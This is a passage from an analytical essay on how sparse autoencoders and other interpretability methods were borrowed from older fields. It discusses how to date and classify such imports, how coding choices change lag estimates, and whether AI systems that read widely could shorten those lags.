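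A commenter under Conjecture's 2022 report on sparse autoencoders worked through a case with one element, where the correct amount is 2 and λ is 1. The loss for an estimate a is then (2 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 1.5. If the correct amount is only 0.4, the loss is smallest at a = 0. The penalty sets weak elements to zero, as intended, but it also makes the method underestimate strong ones.

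Classic sparse coding algorithms search for the best amounts for each data point, adjust the dictionary, and repeat. An autoencoder learns to calculate the amounts in one step. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the calculation is

**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = Mᵀ**c**

and the loss is

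‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

Each row of M is one feature, **c** holds the strengths of the features, ‖**c**‖₁ is the sum of those strengths, and **b** is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every row, because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the features longer and their strengths smaller. The loss has the same two parts as the sparse coding loss, with α in place of λ. Only the one-step encoder differs from sparse coding, and it has a separate history.

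### The record from 1996 to 2023

In 1996, Olshausen and Field minimised a loss of this form on patches of natural images to try to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do. The sum of absolute values was one of the penalties they tried.

Machine learning researchers had taken up sparse coding by 2006, when Andrew Ng co-wrote a paper on faster algorithms for it. Ng's 2011 lecture notes on the sparse autoencoder described a penalty that kept the average activation of each hidden unit close to a small target, such as 0.05. In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed a simpler rule, which keeps the k strongest hidden units and sets the others to zero. These researchers wanted useful features for tasks such as classifying images and were not trying to explain another network.

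Between 2015 and 2019 several groups applied dictionary learning to word embeddings. Yun and colleagues name Faruqui (2015), Arora (2018) and Zhang (2019) as forerunners. Subramanian's group also used a kind of sparse autoencoder for this in 2017. But these embeddings represent a word the same way in every sentence, so the studies did not examine the inner layers of a language model, where a word's representation depends on its context.

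In March 2021, Yun, Olshausen and two colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers, and learned a single dictionary for all of them. One element responded to the word "left". In the earliest layer it responded to the word in any sense, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left the outsiders". A simple classifier that used only this element could tell the verb from other uses of "left" about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5% and 96.3%). The group used an iterative algorithm, not an autoencoder, to calculate how much of each element was present.

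Anthropic's superposition paper followed in September 2022. It set out three ways to deal with superposition, one of which was to work out a network's features after training. Elhage and colleagues did not attempt this in the paper, but they described it as a fairly standard sparse coding problem on a huge scale. For a large language model, they expected to have to break down a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens.

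Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's report in mid-December. On their artificial data, the sparse autoencoder recovered the true features with penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3. It also worked well with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true number of features, which was encouraging because nobody knows the true number for a real network. Their results on a small language model looked too different from the artificial case to interpret with confidence. Sharkey later suspected that they had not trained those autoencoders for long enough.

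Clearer results on language models came in autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with neurons and with the output of two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. They had GPT-4 describe each feature from examples of text that activated it, and a second model used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The sparse features scored well above all the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer model on 4 October.

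### What the 2022 report borrowed

Sharkey's team reasoned that a network probably uses only a few of its features at a time, and that sparse coding might therefore find them. They cite Olshausen and Field's older work as the source of this approach, so a coder can record a borrowing.

The team called the single-layer autoencoder one of the simplest and most scalable sparse coding methods, but gave no reference for it. A coder who dated the method from the cited works would get 1996 and miss the fifteen years of machine learning in between. Nobody would conclude that the team had invented the autoencoder, since it had long been standard course material.

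The team's surprise that the autoencoder recovered the true features is evidence too. They had thought it might reconstruct the data well using features other than the ones that generated it, and they wrote that "a couple of other researchers" working on the problem hadn't expected the result either. People who had borrowed the whole idea, including the theory of when it works, would have been less surprised. The team did cite the textbook proof and a 2022 paper in which James Whittington and colleagues showed that autoencoders can recover the true features under certain constraints. But their surprise suggests that the experiment came before the theory, although the report doesn't give the order. The surprise was also reasonable, because a one-layer encoder only approximates the minimisation that the proof is about.

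The team's contacts also point to neuroscience. Millidge had co-written a 2021 review of predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes its inputs. Trenton Bricken commented on the report, and an appendix tests an idea from a 2022 paper he co-wrote on autoencoders that learn sparse features when their inputs are noisy. Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding, was a co-author of that paper, so Bricken linked the team to him. The citation already establishes that the team borrowed from the 1996 paper, so this link adds little to that case. It matters more for the paper on BERT, which the report never mentions.

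### One import or two

In a comment on the report, someone from Anthropic wrote that the company's researchers had been working on "very similar things", also with autoencoders. The comment came after the report, so a coder has to take the commenter's word for the earlier work. But differences in the details make copying unlikely. Conjecture's team judged whether a learned feature matched a true one by the angle between them, while Anthropic's team used the distance. The teams also started training from different initial values, and only Conjecture's artificial data had correlations between features. The commenter also described tests on a small image classifier that don't appear in the report.

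Bricken and colleagues support this account. They say that after the superposition paper, they explored all three of its proposed solutions themselves, and they describe their autoencoder as "similar to" Sharkey's.

The superposition paper prompted both teams' work and had already named sparse coding as an approach. In a comment that Anthropic later added to the paper, Sharkey's team said their work aimed to address the challenges described in the paper's passage on finding features after a model is trained. "Parallel import" still fits because each group carried out the transfer separately, but their decisions to look at sparse coding had a common cause.

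Cunningham's paper belongs to the same line of work as Sharkey's earlier report. Sharkey supervised the project and co-wrote the paper, which describes its work as building on that report. A coder who counted publications would find three adoptions within a year, but there were only two independent lines of work.

In a later comment on Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that both 2023 papers "used the method identified in the post" or a slight modification of it. Cunningham's paper confirms that the report influenced it. For Bricken's, we can safely conclude only that the methods were similar, because Anthropic was apparently already training autoencoders when the report came out.

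Sharkey estimated that the report had brought forward progress on superposition by between 0.1 and 4 months. He had an interest in a high figure, but even his upper limit is low. If he is right, interpretability would have had the method by about spring 2023 without his team, adding only a few months to the 26 years it had already taken to adopt the idea.

A reviewer on the forum apparently first described the report as a reproduction of Anthropic's results, although the report came out ten months earlier. When Sharkey pointed this out, the reviewer apologised and changed the review to say that Anthropic "then built on" the report. The new wording gets the dates right but implies more influence than the evidence supports. A coder who relied on either version would have misclassified the case.

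### How much a missing citation weighs

It is harder to tell whether Sharkey's team knew of the BERT paper. The 2022 report doesn't cite it. Cunningham and colleagues do, and describe their own approach as similar, so at least one of them knew of it by September 2023, but that is weak evidence of what Sharkey knew in December 2022. Bricken and colleagues credit earlier work that used dictionary learning on neural network activations, a description that fits the BERT paper.

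Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply to such a case in terms of odds. If E is the missing citation, then

P(borrowed | E) / P(reinvented | E) = [P(borrowed) / P(reinvented)] × [P(E | borrowed) / P(E | reinvented)]

A missing citation multiplies the odds that the team borrowed the idea rather than reinvented it by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which borrowers leave out the citation divided by the rate at which reinventors do. Here "reinvented" means that the team thought of applying sparse coding to a transformer without getting the idea from Yun's group.

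Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that borrowers leave out the citation 30% of the time and reinventors 95% of the time. The second figure isn't 100% because some reinventors find the older work after finishing their own and add a reference. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.95, or about 0.32. Starting from even odds, a missing citation lowers the probability of borrowing to 24%, so the coder would still expect about one such case in four to be a borrowing.

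The result depends on the starting point and on how reliably borrowers cite their sources. If interpretability papers cite as few of their influences as the genetics papers that MacRoberts and MacRoberts studied, borrowers omit the citation 70% of the time.

| Probability of borrowing before looking for a citation | If borrowers omit it 30% of the time | If borrowers omit it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
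| 50% | 24% | 42% |
| 80% | 56% | 75% |

A citation that names the older work as the source is much stronger evidence of borrowing. On the figures from the first calculation, borrowers would include one 70% of the time and reinventors at most 5%. The likelihood ratio would be at least 14, which would raise the probability of borrowing from 50% to at least 93%.

Sharkey's team probably didn't use the BERT paper; the chance that it did seems closer to 30% than to 70%. The team had inconclusive results on a language model, so a paper that had found clear features in BERT would have been useful to mention. The subject was also close, and the BERT paper's full title includes the word "superposition". The team's method differed from Yun's in most respects. For example, the team trained a separate autoencoder for each layer it studied, while Yun's group learned one dictionary for all layers. But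 the team could have heard of the BERT paper through Bricken and Olshausen, so "undetermined" is the safer class.

A coder who counted repeated omissions by the same team as independent clues would overstate the evidence against borrowing. Sharkey's team also failed to mention the BERT paper when they summarised their work for Anthropic's superposition paper, and again when they replied to readers under their own report. If the coder gave each of the three omissions a likelihood ratio of 0.32 and multiplied them, the odds of borrowing would fall to about 0.03, a probability of about 3%.

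The calculation is wrong because the three omissions probably have the same cause. An author who forgets a paper when writing a report will usually forget it again when summarising the report. The correct rule is

P(E₁ and E₂ | borrowed) = P(E₁ | borrowed) × P(E₂ | E₁ and borrowed)

and the same for reinvention. Suppose that borrowers who left the paper out once would leave it out again 90% of the time, and reinventors 98% of the time. Each further omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, so all three together bring the probability of borrowing down to 21%. The second and third omissions have lowered it by only three percentage points.

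Evidence for borrowing can be correlated too. The 2022 report cites Olshausen and Field, uses the term "sparse coding" and calls the learned features a dictionary. These three signs aren't independent, because anyone who had read enough to cite Olshausen and Field would also have picked up the words. A difference in method or a dated draft would add more than another shared term, because neither depends on what the researchers remembered to credit.

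### A class for each part

This evidence makes it possible to classify the parts of the 2022 report in more detail.

| Part | Closest older version | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The problem of separating features in superposition | Anthropic's superposition paper, 2022 | Not an import, because it came from within interpretability |
| The loss, which rewards accuracy and sparsity | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Direct borrowing |
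| The one-step encoder | Ng, 2011 | Borrowing, probably from general knowledge of machine learning |
| The finding that the autoencoder recovers known features | Recovery proofs, and Whittington's 2022 paper | Probably reinvention |
| Use on a transformer | Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Undetermined, but not an import in either case |

The finding's classification is the least certain of these. The team might have partly remembered the theory and been surprised only that such a crude encoder was good enough. A coder could also call the finding an ordinary new result, neither borrowed nor reinvented, because the proof the team cites does not cover their autoencoder.

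For the use on a transformer, whether the team knew Yun's work does not change the number of imports, because that work already counts as interpretability under the broad definition. But it does affect which of the two papers a coder should treat as the adoption.

### Neuroscience or machine learning

The argument for neuroscience is that Olshausen and Field published the loss there first and that Sharkey's team cited them for it. Olshausen also helped apply sparse coding to a transformer.

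There is also a good argument that the idea came from machine learning. By 2022, machine learning researchers had been using sparse autoencoders for over a decade, and someone could have learned how to build one without reading any neuroscience. Anthropic's reasons for choosing the method were also typical of machine learning. One was that it scales to large datasets. Bricken and colleagues also worried that the classic algorithms were too powerful and might find features in the activations that the network itself could not use. The sparse autoencoder's one-step encoder resembles a layer of the network, so it should be able to find roughly what the network can.

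Interpretability also reversed the role of neurons in sparse coding, as Anthropic's revised superposition paper points out. Neuroscientists usually treat the neurons as the sparse code and the image as the data being encoded. Interpretability researchers treat the neurons' activations as the data and try to recover a sparse code hidden in them. Taking the idea directly from the 1996 paper would have required this change. Dictionary learning, as computer scientists practise it, doesn't require it because it works on any kind of data.

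In Anthropic's own summary of the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues say that they build on earlier efforts in "neuroscience, machine learning, and statistics", and they don't choose between these fields.

A coder who must name one source field can look for the central idea by checking whether the method still works after removing each part. Yun's group found interpretable features in BERT without an autoencoder, so the encoder is replaceable. Removing the sparsity penalty does more damage. Cunningham and colleagues tested how many features they had to alter to change a language model's answer in a sentence-completion task. They needed fewer sparse features than principal components, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the same autoencoder without the sparsity penalty (α = 0). The penalty is therefore the better candidate for the central idea, so the coder would record neuroscience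 as the source field and 1996 as the date.

The history in machine learning still matters despite this result, because interpretability later took separate ideas from it. In 2024, for example, researchers at OpenAI adopted Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k strongest units. This was a second import, with a lag of more than ten years, and a coder who treated "sparse autoencoders" as one advance would miss it.

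### Five lags for one method

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, Olshausen and Field | March 2021, Yun and colleagues | 25 years |
| 1996, Olshausen and Field | December 2022, Conjecture | 26 years |
| 1996, Olshausen and Field | Autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues | 27 years |
| 2011, Ng | December 2022, Conjecture | 11 years |
| September 2022, superposition paper | December 2022, Conjecture | 3 months |

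The case for 25 years is that an adoption date should mark when a field first used an idea, whether or not anyone noticed, and Yun's group was the first of these to explain a transformer's inner layers with sparse coding. The objection is that Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding, helped write the paper. He brought the idea to transformers himself, which is different from interpretability researchers finding and adopting it. The 2022 report doesn't mention the Yun paper, so it's unclear whether the later work was influenced by it.

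The studies of word embeddings also tried to explain what a model had learned, so the broad definition of interpretability arguably includes them. A coder who counts the first use as the adoption may therefore have to date it even earlier, to 2015, which would make the lag 19 years.

The best date for the sparse autoencoder as a response to superposition is December 2022, because Cunningham's paper builds directly on a report published that month. However, the report describes its results as preliminary and shows the method working only on artificial data. Anthropic's team was working on the same approach at the time, so the first publication may not have been the first use.

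The argument for autumn 2023 is that researchers then had good evidence that the method worked on language models. This date suits someone who wants to know when an idea became useful. But a delay measured to this date includes the months both groups spent getting the method to work, which have nothing to do with how long the idea took to arrive.

Choosing between these three dates changes the lag of more than 25 years by only two years. Choosing a different starting date changes it far more. The 11-year figure measures how long the one-step encoder took to arrive, and would be right for a coder who considers the encoder the central idea.

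The three-month figure uses September 2022 as the need date, assuming that interpretability had no clear use for the method until the superposition paper described the problem. But researchers already knew in 2017 that some neurons respond to unrelated things, and had proposed superposition as the explanation in 2020. The lag is nearly three years if the need date is 2020, and about five if it is 2017.

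The need date also has to match the adoption it is paired with. Pairing September 2022 with Yun's paper of March 2021 would give a lag of minus 18 months. Yun's group evidently had a different need, which was to find structure that probes would miss, because a probe can only test for something the researcher has already thought of. For BERT, this need can't be older than the model, which appeared in October 2018, so the lag to their paper is about two and a half years.

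The superposition paper both described the problem and named sparse coding, so even if September 2022 is the right need date, the three months after it weren't spent searching for the idea. If adopting an idea means deciding that it applies, the lag from the need date is zero, and the three months are the time it took to run the experiments and write them up.

Wider reading might have helped earlier. Computing power was probably not the obstacle in the years just before 2022, since a typical training run for Cunningham's autoencoders took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Somebody who knew sparse coding well could have tried it on BERT soon after the model came out, which would have brought the method to transformers about two and a half years before Yun's paper, or about four years before Conjecture's report. Those figures are a better estimate of the time wider reading could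 have saved than the 26 years between 1996 and 2022.

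## How the coding rules change the average lag and the share of imports

For sparse autoencoders alone, defensible dates gave lags from three months to 27 years. A coder who averages over several advances must choose dates for each and decide which advances to include. Some of these decisions mainly change the share of imports, while others mainly change the average lag.

### Ten advances and their dates

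The ten advances below illustrate how the coding rules change the totals. They are well-known cases with fairly good records rather than a representative sample, so the totals don't show how often interpretability research borrows from other fields. An advance is "native" if it has no known source outside the field.

| Advance | Outside idea | Source date | Adoption date | Lag in years | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
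| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding | 1996 | 2022 | 26 | Borrowed |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | Matching pursuit | 1993 | 2025 | 32 | Borrowed |
| Scores for neurons and attention heads | Causal mediation analysis | 2001 | 2020 | 19 | Borrowed |
| Tests of a network against a simple algorithm | Causal abstraction | 2017 | 2021 | 4 | Borrowed |
| Workspace account of language models | Global workspace theory | 1988 | 2026 | 38 | Undetermined |
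| Probes | Decoding of brain activity | 2001 | 2016 | 15 | Undetermined |
| Superposition | Compressed sensing | 2006 | 2022 | 16 | Undetermined |
| Logit lens | None known | – | 2020 | – | Native |
| Induction heads | None known | – | 2022 | – | Native |
| Function vectors | None known | – | 2023 | – | Native |

The logit lens applies a language model's final output step to its earlier layers, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it.

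Matching pursuit has the longest lag of the four clear borrowings. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published the algorithm in signal processing in 1993. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) turns it into a new kind of sparse autoencoder and names it as the source of the design. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), credits Mallat and Zhang and restates three properties of the algorithm already known in sparse coding.

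The usual sparse autoencoder calculates the strengths of all its features in one step, whereas matching pursuit picks features one at a time. It finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. If **r** is the remainder and **d** is the direction of the chosen feature, scaled to length 1, the next remainder is

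**r**′ = **r** − (**d** · **r**)**d**

This new remainder is at right angles to **d**, so the next step has to explain something else. This helps with concepts that form a hierarchy, because earlier research found that a general concept and its special cases tend to lie at right angles in a network, while special cases on the same level overlap. On an artificial tree of concepts, the new autoencoder preserved this structure and the existing ones did not.

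Some researchers already knew about sparse coding during part of the 32-year lag. Anthropic's researchers had tried several classic sparse coding algorithms by 2023 and preferred the one-step autoencoder. Demba Ba, who co-wrote the matching pursuit paper, came from a group that already used sparse coding on brain recordings. If a coder found an earlier use of matching pursuit on a network's activations, the lag would be shorter.

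A lag of three years, from 2017 to 2020, would fit Thomas Icard's idea of treating a program as a causal model, but not causal abstraction. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interchange interventions in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, and they cite Icard's 2017 paper. They do not cite the important 2017 paper on the theory of causal abstraction by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, which a coder might take as the starting date, and they call their own method "not yet formally grounded".

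A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) adopted the theory in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where they cite Rubenstein and say that they draw on such work. They illustrate their method with a network that adds three numbers. If one part of the network stores the sum of the first two, then copying its activation from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should change the answer from 6 to 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. The theory specifies what such tests prove about the network. The adoption date is therefore 2021 and the lag is four years. Icard co-authored this second paper, so he may have brought the theory to the group, although the order of events doesn't prove it.

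Global workspace theory comes from psychology, where Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues connected the theory with language models in 2026. The row is provisional because the theory may have led them to their method or may only have given them a way to describe their results. The idea could also have reached interpretability through machine learning. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025), a database of recombinations of ideas extracted from the abstracts of AI papers, includes a system for predicting clicks on products that was inspired by the same theory.

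The superposition row treats the hypothesis as the advance, and the hypothesis's origin is unsettled. The theorem that Elhage and colleagues took from compressed sensing was a clear borrowing, with a lag of 12 years. Treating the theorem as the advance instead would raise the number of borrowings from four to five and give a mean lag of 18.6 years.

### Which choices move the share and which move the lag

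If a coder counts only the four clear borrowings as imports, imports make up 40% of the list, with a mean lag of 20.3 years and a median of 22.5. Counting the three undetermined cases as well raises the share to 70%. The mean rises only to 21.4 years, because the three added lags happen to average 23, and the median falls to 19.

Changing the dates affects the average lag, but the share of imports stays at 40% whatever dates the coder picks. The table shows the results of changing one kind of date at a time for the four borrowings. The last row keeps the original dates but counts matching pursuit and sparse coding as one import, because both belong to the same tradition.

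| Coding choice | Share of imports | Mean lag | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 4 of 10 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Later source dates | 4 of 10 | 16.0 | 15 |
| Earlier source dates | 4 of 10 | 22.8 | 27 |
| Earlier adoption dates | 4 of 10 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Later adoption dates | 4 of 10 | 20.5 | 23 |
| Need dates | 4 of 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Matching pursuit merged with sparse coding | 3 of 9 | 16.3 | 19 |

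The later source dates are 2011 for sparse coding (Ng's notes) and 2019 for causal abstraction (a paper by Beckers and Halpern, whose version of the theory Geiger and colleagues used). In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point to another possible source for the autoencoder, a 2010 method by Gregor and LeCun in which a network learns to imitate a step-by-step sparse coding algorithm. That date would make the lag 12 years instead of 11. The earlier source dates are 1992 for mediation analysis (Robins and Greenland) and 2016 for causal abstraction (a paper by Chalupka and colleagues).

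Under the earlier adoption dates, the word embedding studies of 2015, Zhao and Hastie's use of mediation analysis in 2019, and the first interchange interventions in 2020 count as adoptions. The later dates differ from the original ones only for sparse autoencoders, where the adoption date becomes autumn 2023.

*Causal Abstraction* lists a 2015 paper by Chalupka's group as an application of the theory to deep learning. A coder who used 2015 as the adoption date but kept 2017 as the source date would record a lag of minus two years. If both dates are right, they refer to different versions of the theory.

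The date assigned to each need matters far more than any other coding choice. The table dates the need for sparse autoencoders to 2017, when researchers already knew that some neurons respond to unrelated things, so the lag is five years. It dates the need for matching pursuit to 2024, which gives a lag of one year. Hindupur and colleagues cite three studies from that year on hierarchical and other features that the usual autoencoders handle badly.

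The need date for mediation analysis is 2017, which gives a lag of three years. Mueller and colleagues see the first signs of the present wave of causal work in 2017 and 2018, when researchers started to change activations and observe the effects. They suggest that the limits of probing encouraged the search for causal methods. The need date for causal abstraction is 2020, when Geiger's group had a method but no formal theory, and the lag is one year.

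Another coder might move each of these need dates by several years. But even if all four lags were three times as long, their mean would be 7.5 years, well below the 20.3 years measured from the source dates.

### What to do with reinventions

If new evidence showed that the three undetermined cases were reinventions, the coder could leave them out of the average lag, give each a lag of zero, or give each the full gap between the older work and the later one.

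| Treatment of the three reinventions | Mean lag | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| Count each as zero | 11.6 | 4 |
| Give each the full gap | 21.4 | 19 |

Leaving out reinvented ideas gives the average time that borrowed ideas took to arrive. Including them, with the full gap counted for each, gives the average time between an idea existing in another field and interpretability having it, by whatever route. Someone who wants to know how far behind the field was could reasonably use this second average, but should not call it a delay in borrowing.

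Coding a reinvention's lag as zero is the worst of the three rules. It treats the reinvention as an import that arrived in the same year, so a field that often reinvented old ideas would seem to borrow quickly. In the example, the median lag falls from 22.5 years to 4, although no idea moved faster.

### The 17-year figure in medicine

People often say that medical research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found few that were comparable. Balas and Boren, Grant and colleagues, and Wratschko had each estimated 17 years but measured different things.

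| Estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Original research | Use in practice |
| Grant and colleagues (2003) | Earliest of four generations of papers behind an advance in newborn care | Most recent generation |
| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug | Sale of the drug |

These estimates share a figure, but the numbers behind them vary. In the study of newborn care, the time ranged from 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, to 21 years for intravenous feeding. Wratschko's 17 years was the top of a range that began at 10. Balas and Boren added up the lengths of separate stages from different studies. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues allowed for this and got a total of 17 to 23 years.

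They also suggest why different measurements might give the same average of 17 years. Citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, so very long delays are hard to measure, and this may hold the averages below a similar limit. In one study they reviewed, the middle half of the times from a treatment's first description to its first specific use ranged from 0 to 221 years, a spread that no single average describes well.

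The choice of lag affects the estimated return on research. For British research on cardiovascular disease, the yearly return from health benefits was estimated at 9%, assuming a lag of 17 years. The estimate rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

*How long does biomedical research take?* repeated in 2015 that the three estimates covered "different, if overlapping, parts of the process", but the warning had little effect on how people used the 17-year average. According to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, the idea of this average became much more popular after the review by Morris and colleagues, although they had argued against relying on such averages.

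The paper on vaccines is about how the delay might shrink from 17 years to 17 months in an emergency. A lag also depends on how urgently people need the result, so an average from quiet years may poorly predict the lag in a period when many more people work on the problem. The same applies to interpretability if more researchers come to need its methods.

### What a list of completed imports leaves out

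The ten-case table includes only ideas that interpretability researchers have already adopted. It omits useful ideas from other fields that they have not yet used, some of which may have been available for longer than the longest lag in the table.

The effect can be large. Suppose another field publishes two useful ideas every year from 1981 to 2020, and one always takes 5 years to reach interpretability research while the other takes 35. The true average lag is 20 years. By the end of 2025, all 40 fast ideas have arrived but only 10 of the slow ones, so a coder who averages the completed imports gets 11 years.

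Recent sources cause a related problem, because an idea from 2017 can't have a lag of more than nine years by 2026, however slowly it spreads. In the ten-case table, causal abstraction has the newest source and the shortest lag, while global workspace theory has the oldest source and the longest lag. All seven adoption dates fall between 2016 and 2026, but the source dates range from 1988 to 2017, so older sources will almost always have longer lags. The pattern therefore doesn't show that ideas now travel faster.

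The field's recent start, by contrast, raises the average lag. If interpretability began around 2015, when researchers started to train probes on language representations, the lag for matching pursuit could not have been shorter than 22 years. Of the 81 years in the four lags, 55 passed before 2015. A coder could also date the field to 1986, since Mueller and colleagues argue that a paper from that year on training neural networks was already a mechanistic study. The field would then have existed throughout all four lags, although for most of that time its networks were small enough to understand without such tools.

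The missing imports make the average lag too low and the youth of the field makes it high, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. To correct for the missing imports, a coder needs a list of candidate ideas chosen without regard to whether interpretability researchers adopted them, such as every algorithm in an older textbook on sparse coding. An idea from 1993 that they have not adopted by 2026 then enters the data as a lag of more than 33 years. Statisticians call such a value censored and have standard methods for combining censored and completed lags. If interpretability researchers have adopted fewer than half of the candidates, these methods may give only a minimum for the median lag.

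Such a list is hard to draw up fairly, because it should contain only ideas that interpretability could use, and people tend to recognise those only after someone has used them. Including every algorithm avoids this hindsight bias, but adds many ideas that the field will never need.

### What a share of imports can support

Ten familiar examples can't establish a base rate, because they weren't drawn fairly from a defined set of advances. Even if they were a random sample, 4 imports out of 10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share. With 40 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 50%.

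The choice of which methods to count can affect the share of imports more than the size of the sample does. Suppose the coder adds ten sparse autoencoder variants that interpretability researchers designed themselves. The number of imports stays at four, but the share falls from 40% to 20%. Barez and colleagues organise their survey by method, with separate sections for many of these variants, so a coder could sample from it. But the survey also covers principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, older statistical techniques that would raise the share again. A survey is also more likely to include methods that succeeded or at least attracted attention.

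Counting recombination instead of imports raises the share to 5 of 10. It includes the four borrowings as well as function vectors, which combined ideas that interpretability already had. The logit lens might count too, because it applies a known part of the model in a new place. Adding it and the three undetermined cases would bring the share to 9 of 10, leaving out only induction heads, and a definition that broad is of little use to a forecaster.

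Sternlicht and Hope measured recombination on a much larger scale. They trained a language model on hand-labelled abstracts, then ran it on abstracts from several areas of AI published between 2019 and 2024. It extracted 28,164 recombinations of two types. In a "blend", researchers combine concepts into a new approach, and in an "inspiration", they draw on an idea from elsewhere to find a solution.

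| Type | Number | Share that crossed disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Blends | 18,586 | 9.6% |
| Inspirations | 9,578 | 54.1% |
| Both | 28,164 | 24.8% |

About three quarters of the recombinations stayed within one discipline, so recombination in general shouldn't be equated with borrowing from outside. The database also defines disciplines broadly. It treats computer science as one discipline, so an idea that moves from computer vision to language processing doesn't count as crossing a boundary. Under that rule, a coder would record the sparse autoencoder as an internal transfer if they traced it to machine learning, but as a transfer between disciplines if they traced it to neuroscience.

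These percentages are shares of recombinations, so they don't measure what share of all advances came from recombination. Of the 580 abstracts that people labelled, 269 (46%) contained a recombination, but this doesn't measure that share either, because Sternlicht and Hope had first used keywords to find abstracts that were likely to contain one. The database also includes only connections that authors state in the abstract. *From Flat to Hierarchical* states its use of matching pursuit there, so a version extended to 2025 should include it, but any version would miss a source that the authors forgot or thought too familiar to mention.

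A base rate can show how common imports are in a given set of advances under a given coding rule. It doesn't measure how much progress depended on them, since somebody in the field might otherwise have invented the same method a year later. It also can't be used to estimate the chance that the next advance will be an import, unless future advances resemble those in the set.

### Would AI systems that read widely shorten the lag?

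The four imports offer a rough test of whether AI systems that could read every field's literature would speed up research. Their lags add up to 81 years, but by the need dates above, 71 of those years passed before interpretability had the problem each idea addressed. A system that knew all the literature from the need date onwards could therefore have saved at most ten years in total, or two and a half years per import. Some of that time was spent building and testing the methods, which reading can't replace.

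Causal abstraction is the most concrete case. In 2020 Geiger's group had an experimental method but no formal theory for it, although a suitable theory was already in print. A system that suggested the right papers might have saved them up to a year.

One objection is that researchers can also discover a need by reading. Before anyone noticed the puzzling neurons of 2017, someone who knew compressed sensing well might have suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons. The need date would then be earlier, and the possible saving would be more than two and a half years. How much more depends on whether people would have worked on a problem they had not yet run into.

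Another reason to think that the four cases understate the benefit of wide reading is that they leave out ideas nobody has imported yet. Wide reading might help most by finding these ideas, and the average lag would then be a misleading measure of progress. If an AI system helped researchers import an idea from 1960 in 2027, the lag of 67 years would raise the mean of the borrowings from 20.3 to 29.6 years. The field would look slower at borrowing even though it had become better at finding old ideas. The number of imports per year, or the lag from the need date, would be a better measure.

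Sternlicht and Hope tested whether models can suggest recombinations. They gave a model a description of a research problem and asked, for example, what would be a good source of inspiration. The model had to rank possible answers, one of which the original researchers had used. They trained it on papers published before 2024 and tested it on later ones, so its training examples could not have included the answers. They also discarded about 22% of the question-and-answer pairs because the question revealed the answer.

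Training improved the best model's median rank for the real answer from 1,305 to 194. It also raised the share of cases with the real answer in the top ten from 6.1% to 17.8%, and the share reached 19.2% when GPT-4o reordered the leading suggestions. Suggestions ranked above the real answer aren't always bad, because a problem can have several good solutions. In a small study with 100 examples, volunteers who had published research found the system's suggestions almost as helpful for inspiring ideas as the real answers.

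The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to make plausible suggestions from past recombinations. It is weaker evidence about transfers between fields, because 81% of the test questions were about blends, which rarely cross disciplines. The models were also far less capable than the best systems of late 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what AI can suggest now. More importantly, the volunteers only judged the suggestions and nobody carried them out, so the study has no completed imports and no lags.

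A better test would start with current interpretability problems and record the date of each. Some research teams would receive suggestions from an AI system and others would search as usual. The experimenters would then compare how many outside ideas each group used, how long this took, and how much time it lost on suggestions that failed. The lost time matters because when a system produces ten plausible sources for every problem, testing them replaces reading as the step that limits progress.

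A test on past cases would be quicker. One could give a model trained only on text from before 2020 a description of the problem that Geiger's group faced and see whether it proposes causal abstraction. But the person writing the description already knows the answer and may unintentionally reveal it. Even a success would not show that the researchers would have followed the suggestion.

### Two coders, an undetermined class and a range

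At least two people should classify the advances independently, before they discuss them. Sternlicht and Hope's experience suggests how much they may disagree. Their two annotators had scientific PhDs, detailed guidelines and training, and most of their disagreements concerned whether a recombination was present or exactly which words described it. They scored 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, when judging whether an abstract described a recombination. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

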